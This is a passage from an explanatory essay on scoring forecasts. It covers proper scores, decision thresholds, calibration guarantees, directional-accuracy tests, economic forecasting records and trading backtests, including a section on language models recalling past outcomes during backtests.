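The Brier score sets w(c) to 2 at every threshold. Suppose the model forecasts 0.28 and no flood comes. Everyone with a threshold below 0.28 acted unnecessarily and lost c. Integrating 2c from 0 to 0.28 gives 0.28², the Brier penalty. The hit rate puts all its weight on a threshold of one half, where a false alarm and a miss do equal harm, so it is the right score only for someone whose barrier costs 50.

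The next table shows the weight that several scores give to users with thresholds of 10% and 90%, relative to users at 50%. The spherical score is another standard proper score. The last two rows are scores Elliott and colleagues use to represent lopsided groups of users.

| | w(c) | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | all at one half | 0 | all | 0 |
| Brier score | constant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
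| Log score | 1/(c(1 − c)) | 2.8 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Spherical score | (1 − 2c + 2c²)^(−3/2) | 0.48 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Low-threshold score | 1/c | 5 | 1 | 0.56 |
| High-threshold score | 1/(1 − c) | 0.56 | 1 | 5 |

These weights explain why the Brier and log scores rank the two forecasts differently in the earlier example of an event with a 2% chance. A forecast of 0.1% misleads only people with thresholds between 0.1% and 2%, and a forecast of 5% misleads only those with thresholds between 2% and 5%. The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight, and the 0.1% forecast scores better because its errors do users less harm in total. The log score gives so much weight to the lowest thresholds that the 5% forecast scores better.

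### Choosing whose decisions count

The familiar scores give a decision threshold of 10% the same weight as one of 90%. Elliott and colleagues see no obvious reason why that should suit every public forecast. In their example, fishermen and restaurant owners in a coastal town read the same storm forecast. A fisherman who goes out in a storm may lose his boat or his life, so he might stay ashore whenever the chance of a storm is above 25%. A restaurant owner who wrongly expects a storm will have too few staff, so might cut the rota only when the chance is above 75%. If the forecast is 50%, the fishermen stay ashore and the restaurants keep their full staff.

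A forecaster who cares mostly about the fishermen can use the low-threshold score. Its penalty is p if the event does not happen and p − 1 − ln p if it does. Suppose the true chance of a storm is 50%. Under the Brier score, forecasts of 30% and 70% each add 0.04 to the expected penalty. Under the low-threshold score, the 30% forecast adds 0.055 and the 70% forecast adds 0.032, so understating the danger is the worse mistake, though the score is still strictly proper.

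Andreas Buja, Werner Stuetzle and Yi Shen made this more flexible in 2005 with a family of scores whose weights follow a beta distribution, a curve with two adjustable parameters. A developer could set these to put most of the weight near a threshold of 0.1 for people like the shop owner. Putting all of it there would be a mistake, because the score would not reward the forecaster for distinguishing a 28% risk from a 90% one.

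According to Elliott and colleagues, the choice of strictly proper score matters very little when fitting a model that can represent the true probabilities, because with enough data every such score leads to the same answer. If the model cannot represent them, different scores can produce different forecasts and different decisions. Elliott and colleagues found such effects in simulations where the data lacked certain symmetries, though the size of the effects depends on the case. Since no forecasting model is exactly right, whoever picks the training score also favors some users over others, even if unintentionally.

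### Comparing forecasters at every threshold

An evaluator can put off choosing the weights by plotting each forecaster's average penalty at each threshold, which Ehm and colleagues call a Murphy diagram. If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, that forecaster is at least as good for every user with a simple choice of whether to act, and therefore under every proper score. The evaluator only has to check thresholds at, and just below, the probabilities the forecasters stated, because on past data the gap between two curves changes linearly between consecutive stated probabilities.

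The curves for models X and Y cross, so no single number could show which model is better at each threshold. X is better for users with thresholds between 0.09 and 0.28, while Y is better for those with thresholds between 0.02 and 0.09 or between 0.28 and 0.60.

Which of two forecasters is better often seems to depend on the decision threshold. Ehm and colleagues looked at artificial data designed to resemble a public forecasting survey, with ten forecasters and 21 events. Only three of the 45 pairs had one forecaster who was at least as good as the other at every threshold.

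The researchers' two examples with real data gave different results. Over 186 quarters, the Survey of Professional Forecasters did better at every threshold than a statistical model based on interest rates in giving the probability of a US recession in the current quarter. The statistical evidence was clear only at low thresholds, and the professionals had the advantage of data from within the quarter. For inflation, the researchers compared the professionals' numerical forecasts with those from the Michigan Survey of Consumers over 129 quarters. Here, a threshold is the inflation rate above which someone would act, and gains and losses grow with inflation's distance from it. The professionals did better at low thresholds and consumers at high ones, perhaps because consumers' forecasts were more accurate during the high inflation of the years up to 1992. But at every threshold, the range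 of uncertainty included zero difference between them.

Ehm and colleagues do not think a similar breakdown into simple decisions is feasible when there are three or more possible outcomes, so there is no single range of thresholds to plot.

### Granger and Pesaran's case, and the Kuipers score

Economists took up this approach later than meteorologists did. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Forecast Evaluation* (1996), Granger and Pesaran proposed judging forecasts by their average realized value to the decision maker. In *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy* (2000), they argued for linking forecast evaluation more closely to decision-making, and observed that standard textbooks on economic forecasting hardly mentioned the idea. The argument is that a forecast exists to be used, so an error matters to the extent that it changes what the user does and gets. In *Forecasting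 and Decision Theory* (2006), Granger and Machina add that comparisons of rival forecasts should account for the user's preferences, opportunities and constraints. Two people could therefore rank the same pair of forecasts differently without either being wrong.

The 2000 paper also connected two measures that had grown up separately. Meteorologists use the Kuipers score, which is

H − F

where H is the share of events that the forecaster called (the meteorologists' "hit rate") and F is the share of non-events that the forecaster wrongly called as events. This is Peirce's measure from 1884, which for Finley's tornadoes is 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.523. Always calling "no tornado" scores zero, and so does always calling "tornado".

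Finance has tests of market timing, the ability to predict whether a market will rise or fall. A standard test adds the share of rises that the forecaster predicted correctly to the share of falls predicted correctly, and checks whether the total is above 1. If a rise counts as the event, the total is H + (1 − F), which is above 1 exactly when the Kuipers score is above zero. A model that predicts "up" every day in a rising market gets every rise right and every fall wrong, so its total is 1 and its Kuipers score is zero, however high its plain hit rate.

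In the flood example, the "no flood" calls also have a Kuipers score of zero. If the model instead warns whenever the probability of a flood is above 0.1, it catches 93% of floods but also warns in 42% of the weeks without one. Its Kuipers score is then 0.51, although only 63% of its calls are right, compared with 85% for always calling "no flood". A developer who wants a directional score can therefore avoid the worst of the flood problem by choosing the threshold with costs in mind and scoring the calls with H − F.

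The Kuipers score still depends only on counts. *A statistical test for forecast evaluation under a discrete loss function* (Eransus and Novales, 2014) warns that tests based only on how often each forecast-outcome pair occurs can easily mislead because of how they define a forecast that is not useful. A trader who correctly predicts many small rises but misses one crash can have a good Kuipers score and a large loss, so Blaskowitz and Herwartz want the loss function to include the size of the realized moves.

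### Relative economic value in weather forecasting

Weather forecasters have turned the cost–loss problem into a routine test. *GenCast* (2023), which describes an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, traces the underlying decision model back to 1952. The evaluator works out what a user would have spent by acting on the forecasts and places it on a scale between two reference points:

relative economic value = (cost without forecast − cost with forecast) / (cost without forecast − cost with perfect forecast)

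"Without forecast" means knowing only how often the event happens. The value is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one that doesn't improve decisions, and negative for one that makes them worse. The flood probabilities score 4/8.5 = 0.47 for the shop owner, and the "no flood" calls score −5/8.5 = −0.59.

Evaluators usually plot a forecast's value against the cost–loss ratio, because the ratio varies so much between users. *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023) notes that value always peaks where the ratio equals the event's base rate. If the shop's barrier cost 15, matching the 15% base rate, the forecast's relative value would be 6.5/12.75 = 0.51, which is also the Kuipers score of the flood warnings. Relative value equals the Kuipers score for any user whose ratio matches the base rate, so the score gives the forecast's value to the user it helps most.

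The average user can be much worse off than that. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) reports that Murphy showed in 1969 that if users' cost–loss ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the overall value equals the forecast's skill on the Brier score. For the flood forecasts that is only 0.13, because most of those imagined users have ratios above 0.28 and would never act on either forecast. The ratios of people who worry about severe weather are probably not spread evenly. *GenCast* concentrates on ratios of about 0.01 to 0.2, which it describes as more typical, while the Brier score puts 80% of its weight above 0.2.

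Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026) show in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* how far a forecast's value can diverge from its accuracy. They started with Aardvark Weather, an AI model that turns raw observations into a single forecast. They made it produce 49 different forecasts for each occasion by adding learned noise at one stage and randomly switching off parts of the network at another. The share of these forecasts that predict an event serves as the event's probability. They tested the original and modified models on a year of weather held out of training, using events such as a temperature in the top or bottom tenth for the location.

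Averaging the 49 forecasts reduced the typical error by 13.6% at ten days ahead. The gain in value was much larger. By day ten, the original model's peak relative economic value had fallen to 0.07, while the probabilistic version's was still 0.32. At one day ahead, the probabilities were also useful to a wider range of users, those with cost–loss ratios between about 0.01 and 0.89, compared with about 0.06 to 0.56 for the single forecast.

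Some of that gain could come from the better average forecast rather than the probabilities. The results at weather stations help to separate the two. Over the Pacific, the averaged temperature forecasts were up to 13% less accurate than Aardvark's at two to four days ahead, yet the probabilities had more decision value at every lead time. This result rests on only about 30 stations. For wind speed, the average error was 10–17% lower at all lead times, but from day five the gain in value was only 0.02 to 0.04, because neither version was much use for predicting extreme winds by then.

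The evaluator's choice of threshold also affects the result. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) uses each user's own cost–loss ratio as the threshold, which assumes that users take the probabilities at face value. (Its models struggled to help users with ratios below 0.01 for rain and wind.) *MW-Nowcast* (2026), a study of six-hour rain forecasts, tries all the available thresholds and reports the highest value for each user. For the shop owner, Model Y would score −0.59 by the first method and 0.47 by the second, with the higher score coming from acting on a forecast of 0.09. The second method measures what a user could gain after learning to correct the model, and largely hides miscalibration. For a new model with no track record, the first method's score is closer to the value users will get.

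### Serving users whose costs are unknown

The main objection to scoring by value is that a developer usually doesn't know its users' costs. A weather service might survey its farmers and airports, but a company with a general-purpose language model will never learn why its users ask about inflation, and their thresholds for acting could have any value.

Using the Brier score instead does not protect every user. In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) give an example in which half of all events happen and a forecaster who states only 0% or 100% is right 80% of the time. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 from always forecasting the base rate of 50%. Suppose a user can bet on each event, winning 0.9 if it happens and losing 0.1 if it does not, or bet against it, winning 0.1 if it does not happen and losing 0.9 if it does. A user who knows only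 the base rate bets on every event and makes 0.40 per event on average, while one who follows the forecaster makes 0.30. Like the shop owner, this user should act on any probability above 10%, and loses 0.9 each time the forecaster wrongly says 0%. The researchers prove that, under any bounded proper score, a forecaster can beat the base rate while some user does worse by trusting the forecasts than by relying on the base rate.

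Calibration would fix the problem in this example. If the forecaster replaced 0% with 20% and 100% with 80%, the user would bet on every event and make 0.40 again. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a user's regret, meaning the payoff lost by following the forecasts instead of the base rate, is at most four times the calibration error when payoffs lie between −1 and 1. They define U-calibration error as the largest regret of any user with payoffs in that range. An evaluator can estimate it to within a factor of two by checking one threshold at a time, much as in a Murphy diagram.

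Zero U-calibration error guarantees only that users do no worse than they would by relying on the base rate. A forecaster could give 75% to every event that happens and 25% to every event that doesn't. Its U-calibration error would be zero, but someone who acts only above 80% would miss every event. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, therefore propose a stricter measure, the calibration decision loss. It is the most that any user with payoffs between 0 and 1 could gain by replacing each stated probability with the actual frequency of the events given that probability.

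This measure is often much smaller than the usual calibration error. In Hu and Wu's example, it rains on 20% of the days with a 40% forecast and on 80% of the days with a 60% forecast. The calibration error is 0.2, but a person who takes an umbrella at 50% or more loses nothing, because the forecast and the real chance are always on the same side of 50%. Someone who takes one at 30% or more does lose, because they carry it on days when the real chance is 20%. If the calibration error is e, the loss to the worst-affected user is between e² and 2e. For the earlier model with a calibration error of 0.07, that loss could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.14 per decision.

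*Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) states that a predictor is calibrated if and only if no user has swap regret, whatever decision they face. Swap regret is what a user could have gained by consistently replacing one action with another, such as putting up the barrier every time the forecast had led her to leave it down. Roth and Shi's *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (2024) gives a forecasting method that keeps this regret low for all users at once, but its bound on regret grows with the number of actions a user has. The bound for Hu and Wu's method does not depend on that number.

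So a developer can protect users from harm without knowing their costs, but the forecasts may still not help them. A model that forecasts a 15% chance of flood every week has no calibration decision loss, but it doesn't help the shop owner. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra even proved in 1998 that a forecaster can become calibrated in the long run without knowing anything about what will happen next, by choosing its probabilities at random in a way that depends on its past errors.

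The guarantees have conditions that may not hold for people who use language models. Users must know their own payoffs and choose the best action for the stated probability. Payoffs must be bounded and add up over many decisions, which excludes a trader who can be ruined by one bet. The protection also applies only to the whole run of forecasts. If a model is overconfident about inflation and underconfident about elections, the errors can cancel out while someone who asks only about inflation loses money. For questions with several possible answers, Kleinberg and colleagues show that good calibration on each answer separately is not enough.

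Checking the guarantee also takes a lot of data. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) proves that the error in estimating this kind of calibration cannot shrink faster than 1/√T, where T is the number of resolved forecasts. Even when a forecaster correctly gives 50% to each of T fair coin tosses, the results will often suggest that a user could have gained about that much by acting differently. With 400 resolved forecasts, 1/√T is 0.05, so an evaluator could not reliably tell a harmless model from one that makes some of its users lose a few percent of what is at stake in each decision.

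## Past economic forecasts scored by direction and by error

Economists have published forecasts of interest rates, growth and inflation for decades, so researchers can check which scores would have identified the forecasts that made money for their users. The case for judging forecasts by direction is based largely on that record, especially a 1991 study of interest rates.

### Forecasts that sold despite their errors

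Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, asked why firms that want to maximize profit pay for professional forecasts when a naive model often does about as well on mean absolute error or root mean squared error. Either the firms were wasting their money or these measures did not capture what they were paying for.

Leitch and Tanner calculated the profit from trading on forecasts of the interest rate on US Treasury bills. According to Dorfman and McIntosh (1997), in *Economic Criteria for Evaluating Commodity Price Forecasts*, profit had no significant correlation with root mean squared error, and the correlation often had the wrong sign, with larger errors accompanying higher profits. Directional accuracy was significantly correlated with profit, so Leitch and Tanner suggested it as a better guide to a forecast's quality. They added that if their results were robust, least-squares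 regression, which fits models by minimizing squared error, might be the wrong tool for many studies of economic behavior.

Dorfman and McIntosh cite two earlier studies, one by Figlewski and Urich and one by Hein and Spudeck, in which profit was unrelated to the size of forecast errors. *Directional accuracy, forecasting error and the profitability of currency trading* (2015) reports that profit was more closely related to directional accuracy than to error size across 45 currency pairs.

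*Has Macro Forecasting Failed*, a 1992 article, compares economists' forecasts with several naive models, including "no change", historical averages and simple extrapolation. The economists had the lower root mean squared error in every comparison it lists. This weakens the puzzle's premise, because buyers of economists' forecasts may have been getting some accuracy for their money.

Leitch and Tanner (1995), in *Professional economic forecasts*, scored professional forecasts of gross national product (GNP), a measure of a country's total output, by direction. Evaluations over the previous twenty years had used error measures and usually concluded that professional forecasts were little better than predicting no change or extrapolating with a simple statistical model. Leitch and Tanner found that the professionals beat these alternatives on direction. They found no systematic relationship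 between directional accuracy and the earlier studies' error measures.

In 1995, Leitch and Tanner preferred direction as a criterion because they had found in 1991 that it tracked profit in interest-rate trading. But a manufacturer who buys a GNP forecast to plan production may not profit from it in the same way.

### How far the interest-rate result carries

In 1992, the *International Journal of Forecasting* published Robert Fildes's commentary on Leitch and Tanner's 1991 paper, along with a wider debate about error measures. In a comment published with Armstrong and Collopy (1992), *Generalization and Communication Issues in the Use of Error Measures*, the finance researcher Stephen Taylor wrote that serious claims about forecasts in finance usually come with an evaluation of the consequences for people in the market. Leitch and Tanner had attempted such an evaluation. Taylor also warned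 against applying the results of one forecasting competition to a different context.

That warning applies to the interest-rate result too, because the trading rule partly determines which score tracks profit. Dorfman and McIntosh describe a rule similar to one of Leitch and Tanner's. The trader buys one contract if the forecast is for a rise, sells one if it is for a fall, and otherwise keeps the current position. If the forecast change is x and the actual change is y, the profit on each forecast of a rise or fall, before costs, is

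sign(x) × y

The size of x does not appear, so a forecast's squared error can affect profit only through any connection it has with the sign.

Now suppose a trader buys x units, staking more when she expects a larger move, and the risk of holding x units costs her the equivalent of x²/2. Her payoff is

xy − x²/2 = ½[y² − (x − y)²]

The forecaster has no influence over y², so this trader makes the most money from the forecaster with the lowest squared error.

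In the earlier example of six economic releases, forecaster B got every direction right but predicted surprises three times too large, while forecaster A got every direction wrong but stayed close to the consensus. Suppose prices moved one for one with the surprises. A trader who always traded one unit in the predicted direction would gain 8 with B's forecasts and lose 8 with A's. A trader who sized her positions by the forecasts would, after a deduction for risk, lose 18 with B's and only 0.83 with A's.

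Leitch and Tanner's finding therefore applies best to people who make a two-way choice with a fixed stake. A company deciding whether to lock in today's borrowing rate is in roughly that position. The finding only partly applies to a central bank, because a forecast of inflation above target may lead it to raise interest rates, but it still has to decide by how much.

Even with a fixed stake, a hit rate doesn't fully measure the value of forecasts. Dorfman and McIntosh point out that when the size of price swings varies over time, profit can depend more on when a forecast is right than on how often. In their simulations of futures trading in 1988, forecasts with 60% accuracy were worth about $2,500 a year to a trader of one corn contract and $18,800 to a trader of one soybean contract.

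### Testing whether directional skill is luck

Suppose growth rises in 80 of 100 quarters, and a forecaster with no information says "up" in 80 quarters picked at random. The expected hit rate is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

where the first product is the chance of correctly calling a rise and the second is the chance of correctly calling a fall. If the forecaster's actual hit rate is 70%, someone who compares it with a coin toss will see twenty points of skill, when the real margin is two.

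A hit rate of 70% with those totals means the following calls:

| | Growth rose | Growth fell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster said "up" | 65 | 15 | 80 |
| Forecaster said "down" | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Random calls would have correctly predicted 64 rises and four falls on average, so the forecaster's apparent skill amounts to one more of each.

Roy Henriksson and Robert Merton developed a test for this in 1981. It uses the market-timing total from the previous section, the share of rises that the forecaster called plus the share of falls. Here that is 65/80 + 5/20 = 1.0625, slightly above the value of 1 that indicates no skill. The test then asks how often luck would do as well:

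1. Hold the row and column totals of the table fixed.
2. Imagine scattering the 20 "down" calls at random over the 100 quarters, and compute the chance of catching each possible number of falls.
3. Add up the chances for the observed number and every higher one.

The chance of catching five or more of the 20 falls by luck is 36%, so the record is poor evidence of skill. For the chance of doing as well by luck to be below 5%, the forecaster would have to catch eight falls, which with these totals means a hit rate of 76%.

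Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann's test, from 1992, starts from the hit rate itself. Let u be the share of "up" calls, v the share of rises and n the number of forecasts. The steps are:

1. Compute the hit rate expected from unrelated calls, uv + (1 − u)(1 − v).
2. Subtract it from the actual hit rate.
3. Divide the difference by its standard error, which is about 2√(u(1 − u)v(1 − v)/n).

If the forecaster has no skill and n is large, the result follows a standard normal distribution, so a value above 1.64 occurs by chance only about 5% of the time. In the example, the value is 0.02/0.032, or about 0.6. With 50 rises and 50 "up" calls, the same 70% hit rate would give a value of 4, which is very strong evidence of skill.

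Someone who said "up" every quarter would have had a higher hit rate, 80%, without showing any skill. Blaskowitz (2009) notes in *A Forecast Evaluation of PCA-Based Adaptive Forecasting Schemes* that maximizing the hit rate is a different goal from making directional forecasts that correlate with the outcomes.

Neither test accounts for the size of the errors. The Economics Network shows this with two forecasts of an artificial series of 100 values. One has a mean squared error of 11 and a Pesaran–Timmermann value of 0.75, so it shows no clear skill at direction. The other has a mean squared error of 44,558 but a Pesaran–Timmermann value of 10.05, the highest possible with 100 forecasts, so it must have got every direction right. *Categorical Forecasts and Non-Categorical Loss Functions* (2020) proposes a related test for users who care about the return on an asset as well as its direction.

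Both tests also assume that the outcome and forecast in one period are unrelated to those in the next. This rarely holds for economic data, because growth and interest rates tend to move in the same direction for several periods in a row. If both the outcomes and the forecasts changed direction at most once a year, the 100 quarters would contain only 25 separate cases, and the true standard error would be twice as large. Blaskowitz and Herwartz (2014), in *Testing the value of directional forecasts in the presence of serial correlation*, confirmed in simulations that the standard tests indicate skill too often in such data. They propose a bootstrap, which estimates the role of luck by repeatedly resampling the data.

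### Professional and official forecasters

*Directional accuracy tests of long-term interest rate forecasts* (2003) examined one-year forecasts from *The Wall Street Journal*'s panel of economists. Few of the economists predicted even the direction of long-term interest rates well enough to rule out chance at the 5% level. The others may still have had some skill, because one-year forecasts take a long time to accumulate. Someone with twenty independent forecasts would need fifteen right to pass such a test.

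Official bodies usually forecast growth and inflation together, and policymakers read them together. In *A simple method for joint evaluation of skill in directional forecasts*, Sitthiyot and Holasut (2023) scored both forecasts from Thailand's central bank, Fiscal Policy Office, and national planning council (NESDC). The forecasts were made one year ahead and cover 2001 to 2021, except the Fiscal Policy Office's, which start in 2003. The researchers first counted how often each body got the direction of change right. They then counted a forecast as correct only if it also came within half a percentage point of the outcome.

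| | Right direction | Right direction and within half a point |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of Thailand, growth | 18 of 21 | 7 of 21 |
| Bank of Thailand, inflation | 16 of 21 | 8 of 21 |
| Fiscal Policy Office, growth | 14 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| Fiscal Policy Office, inflation | 15 of 19 | 10 of 19 |
| NESDC, growth | 15 of 21 | 6 of 21 |
| NESDC, inflation | 14 of 21 | 7 of 21 |

Luck is unlikely to explain how often the Bank of Thailand predicted the direction of growth correctly. By Henriksson and Merton's method, random calls would do as well about 0.2% of the time. The NESDC predicted the direction of inflation correctly in 14 of 21 forecasts, but random calls would do as well 14% of the time, so its record is weak evidence of skill.

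Sitthiyot and Holasut summarize each record with an index on which 1 is perfect and 0 is random guessing, and combine the growth and inflation values into a joint score. The Bank of Thailand came first with 0.623, ahead of the Fiscal Policy Office with 0.529 and the NESDC with 0.387. The joint score doesn't measure whether a forecaster got both directions right in the same year, so one who is right about growth in some years and inflation in others can score as well as one who is right about both together. The difference matters because a central bank would respond very differently to high inflation in a boom than in a slump.

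The researchers conclude that once the half-point limit applies, the three bodies are at best a little better than guesswork. That conclusion seems too harsh. Thai growth had a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points over the period, compared with 1.3 for the Bank of Thailand's forecasts. Good forecasts of an outcome that is hard to predict should vary less than the outcome does, so they will often miss by more than half a point.

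The index values for the half-point test are also unreliable. The formula treats a forecast with the right direction but too large an error as if its direction were wrong, so random guesses would score well below zero. The formula gives −0.33 when applied to the published counts for the Bank of Thailand's growth forecasts, but the paper reports 0.164.

The half-point limit comes from the Fiscal Policy Office, which uses a range of that width around its own forecasts, so the counts allow a rough check on the calibration of its ranges. Growth fell inside the range in at least five and at most ten of the 19 years, depending on how close the five forecasts with the wrong direction came. Inflation fell inside its range in between ten and 14 years. Someone who expected the growth range to hold nine times out of ten would have been badly misled, even though the office predicted the direction correctly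 in 14 of the 19 years.

Sitthiyot and Holasut argue that direction should come first and that forecasters can adjust the size of their errors later. That adjustment works when the errors follow a pattern, like forecaster B's constant exaggeration, but it is hard to tell a pattern from noise with about twenty annual forecasts.

### Crediting each call with the size of the move

Blaskowitz and Herwartz offer a compromise between counting signs and measuring errors. A forecaster gains the size of the actual move when the call is right and loses the same amount when it is wrong:

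score = +|move| if the direction is right, −|move| if it is wrong

For a share, this score is the profit or loss from buying one share when the forecast is a rise and short-selling one when it is a fall. The average score equals the average size of the moves multiplied by (2W − 1), where W is the hit rate weighted by the size of each move, so the same calls raise both measures.

They also allow a different payoff for each combination of forecast and outcome. Suppose that when the forecast is for a rise, an investor earns a small fee by promising to buy shares at a fixed price, and otherwise she keeps her money in cash. A wrong "up" call could cost her far more than a wrong "down" call. A company deciding whether to raise production by 3% could use the effect on its sales as the payoff. Blaskowitz presents the approach as a middle way between a full analysis of one user's decisions and a general-purpose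 error measure.

Blaskowitz and Herwartz also claim that their measure is less sensitive than squared error to outlying forecasts. Blaskowitz's thesis gives an example using 100 statistical models that forecast the two-year euro swap rate, a market interest rate, five days ahead. Each model made 80 forecasts between September and December 2001. One model ranked 65th on mean squared error and 47th on directional value, the money made by trading on its predicted directions. Its 14th forecast was far from anything previously observed in the rate. When Blaskowitz removed every model's 14th forecast, this model rose to fourth on mean squared error but stayed 47th on directional value.

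The published averages imply that this one forecast missed by about a percentage point, against a typical miss of about 0.16 points, and accounted for a third of the model's total squared error. The miss did little harm to a trader with a fixed stake, but a trader who staked more on larger predicted moves would have had no warning from the directional measure.

The measure is robust to extreme forecasts, because their size doesn't affect the score, but not to extreme outcomes. If a market crashes once in a sample of small daily moves, a model's forecast of the direction that day can decide the ranking. This fairly reflects the money at stake for a trader, but it leaves a developer who is comparing two models' skill with much of the evidence coming from a few days.

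### Language models may remember the answers

Leitch and Tanner could use old forecasts because economists had made them before the outcomes were known. Language models have no comparable record for most of the past. A researcher in 2026 can ask a model to forecast 2009 as if the year were 2008, but the model's training data probably covers the financial crisis. Researchers often tell the model to ignore everything after the forecast date, but this instruction may not work.

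*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) checks whether models follow that instruction. In one example, the model receives three facts about the US economy in May 2005: an interest rate of 3.0%, growth of 3.6% and inflation of 3.5%. The prompt tells it to use no other knowledge from after May 2002 and asks for the interest rate a year ahead. The researchers then repeat the prompt with the same figures and instruction, but say that the date is February 2030. A model that follows the instruction should have no reason to change its answer, so a change suggests that it is using what it knows about 2005 and later.

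Researchers tested three open-weight models from 2025 (Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1). For each of 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025, they collected 100 answers with the real date and 100 with a fake one, for interest rates, inflation and growth. They compared the two sets of answers with a statistical test, adjusting for the number of dates. All three models failed on all three quantities.

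The differences were especially large around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. In November 2008, the figures in the prompt were growth of 0.8%, inflation of 3.7% and an interest rate of 1%. With the real date, the models mostly treated these as the start of a recession and gave lower forecasts for all three quantities. With the fake date, their responses emphasized inflation more. The figures for May 2021 were similar, with growth of 0.4% and inflation of 4.2%, but the real date produced higher growth forecasts because the models associated it with the recovery from the pandemic.

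A model's explanation does not reliably show whether it remembered the outcome. DeepSeek-V3.1 did not always refer to real events when it explained its 2008 forecasts. It repeatedly argued that the historically low interest rate made falling output a bigger risk than inflation, which sounds sensible even without knowledge of the crisis. For the 2005 example, Kimi-K2 reasoned from the rate rises of the 1990s and forecast 5.0% for May 2006, exactly the rate the Federal Reserve had set by then. That answer could have come from good reasoning, memory or luck.

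The researchers also ran a version in which the models could use knowledge up to the forecast date but not beyond it, and all three failed again. A model could fail this version because it knows what happened next, or because it knows far more about the circumstances of a past date than it will know about dates after its training. The second kind of knowledge is legitimate, but it still makes a backtest overstate future performance. Qwen3 gave some direct evidence of the first kind when it was asked, as of August 2008, about inflation over the following year and referred to the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

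A model could also fail just because it reacts to dates. To check, Eliseev and Seleznev moved the cutoff to August 2025, close to the models' release, and varied the fake date up to 2035. The answers changed, and Qwen3's growth forecasts depended on the month, but in most of the cases they examined the changes were much smaller than the gap between answers under real and fake dates. The tests show that telling a model to forget isn't enough to make a backtest trustworthy. They don't measure how much memory improves a model's accuracy, and they cover only three models and one style of prompt, which is too little to draw firm conclusions about newer systems.

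Remembering past outcomes may inflate a model's directional scores more than its error scores. A model that vaguely remembers a recession after 2008 can get the direction of growth right, but a low squared error requires a forecast close to the actual figure. Eliseev and Seleznev cite a 2025 study by Crane and colleagues in which models asked to recall US growth returned a mixture of first estimates and later revisions. Such a mixture would make the remembered sizes less accurate but leave most of the signs correct, so a backtest could make a model look better at predicting direction than magnitude even if it had no skill at either.

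Eliseev and Seleznev suggest that forecasts with fake dates might one day serve as a fairer backtest, but only for a model that passes their tests. Some researchers have trained models whose knowledge stops at a particular year. These models are several orders of magnitude smaller than current language models, so we can learn little from them about the systems people use. The remaining option is to score models only on figures published after their release, as Zhao and colleagues do.

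## Backtests of trading signals

A trading backtest's result depends on both the forecasts and the rule that turns them into trades, so the same forecasts can look profitable under one rule and unprofitable under another.

### From a signal to a return

Traders call a forecast that they act on a signal. A simple backtest repeats three steps each day:

1. Convert the signal into a position, such as +1 for holding one unit of the asset or −1 for betting on a fall.
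2. Multiply the position by the asset's next move.
3. Subtract a cost for every unit bought or sold.

Suppose a share moves by +1%, −1%, +1% and −4% on four days, and the signals are "up", "down", "up" and "up". Three of the four calls are right, but a trader who always stakes one unit loses 1% before costs because the one mistake falls on the day with the largest move. If the forecast for that day were weak and she staked only 0.2 units, she would gain 2.2%. If she staked one unit each time but acted on each signal a day late, she would lose 6%. Trading costs of 0.1% per unit would lower each result by 0.6 percentage points.

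### The cash value of a hit rate

Imad Moosa and John Vaz conclude in *Directional accuracy, forecasting error and the profitability of currency trading* that getting the direction right is neither necessary nor sufficient for a profitable trade. Interest is one reason. A trader who correctly predicts that the euro will rise, and borrows dollars at 5% to hold euros at 2%, still loses about 2% over a year if the euro rises by only 1%. Someone who holds the currency with the higher interest rate can make money even if it falls slightly.

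Moosa and Vaz tested three models: a monetary model, one that assumed exchange rates offset differences in price levels, and one that extrapolated from the exchange rate's past. Directional accuracy was still the better guide to profit across their 45 currency pairs. But ten currencies are enough to make 45 pairs, and pairs that share a currency tend to move together, so this is weaker evidence than 45 separate markets would give.

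The profit from a given hit rate depends on how far prices move relative to trading costs. Dorfman and McIntosh estimated this profit for the corn and soybean futures markets of 1988, where traders buy and sell contracts to deliver crops at a later date. They generated random forecasts that were right a chosen share of the time and traded one contract on them for 250 days, at a cost of $50 per completed trade, repeating this 5,000 times for each hit rate. The table gives the average annual profit after a very small deduction for risk.

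| Hit rate | Corn | Soybeans |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −$6,181 | −$6,280 |
| 55% | −$1,699 | $6,421 |
| 60% | $2,503 | $18,775 |
| 70% | $11,061 | $44,474 |
| 80% | $19,693 | $69,350 |
| 100% | $36,975 | $120,361 |

Almost all of the loss at a 50% hit rate comes from trading costs. Random calls change direction on about half of the 250 days, and 125 trades at $50 each cost $6,250. A trader needed a hit rate of about 57% to break even in corn but only 52% or 53% in soybeans, where the price swings were worth more. A model with a 55% hit rate would have lost money in corn and made money in soybeans. The simulation placed mistakes at random, so real forecasts could do better or worse than these figures.

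Dorfman and McIntosh also used real forecasts of hog prices from an economic model, a statistical model and a university's experts. Each quarter from 1977 to 1992, a simulated trader followed whichever source had scored best over the previous year. Choosing by mean squared error earned an average of $341 a quarter, and choosing by past profit earned $669. Choosing by profit adjusted for risk earned between $669 and $911, depending on how much the trader disliked risk. This evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that squared error is far inferior for this purpose, because quarterly profits had a standard deviation of at least $2,000, giving each average a standard error of about $260. A year's record also contains only four forecasts, too few to measure a source's squared error well.

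### Why a tiny R² can be valuable

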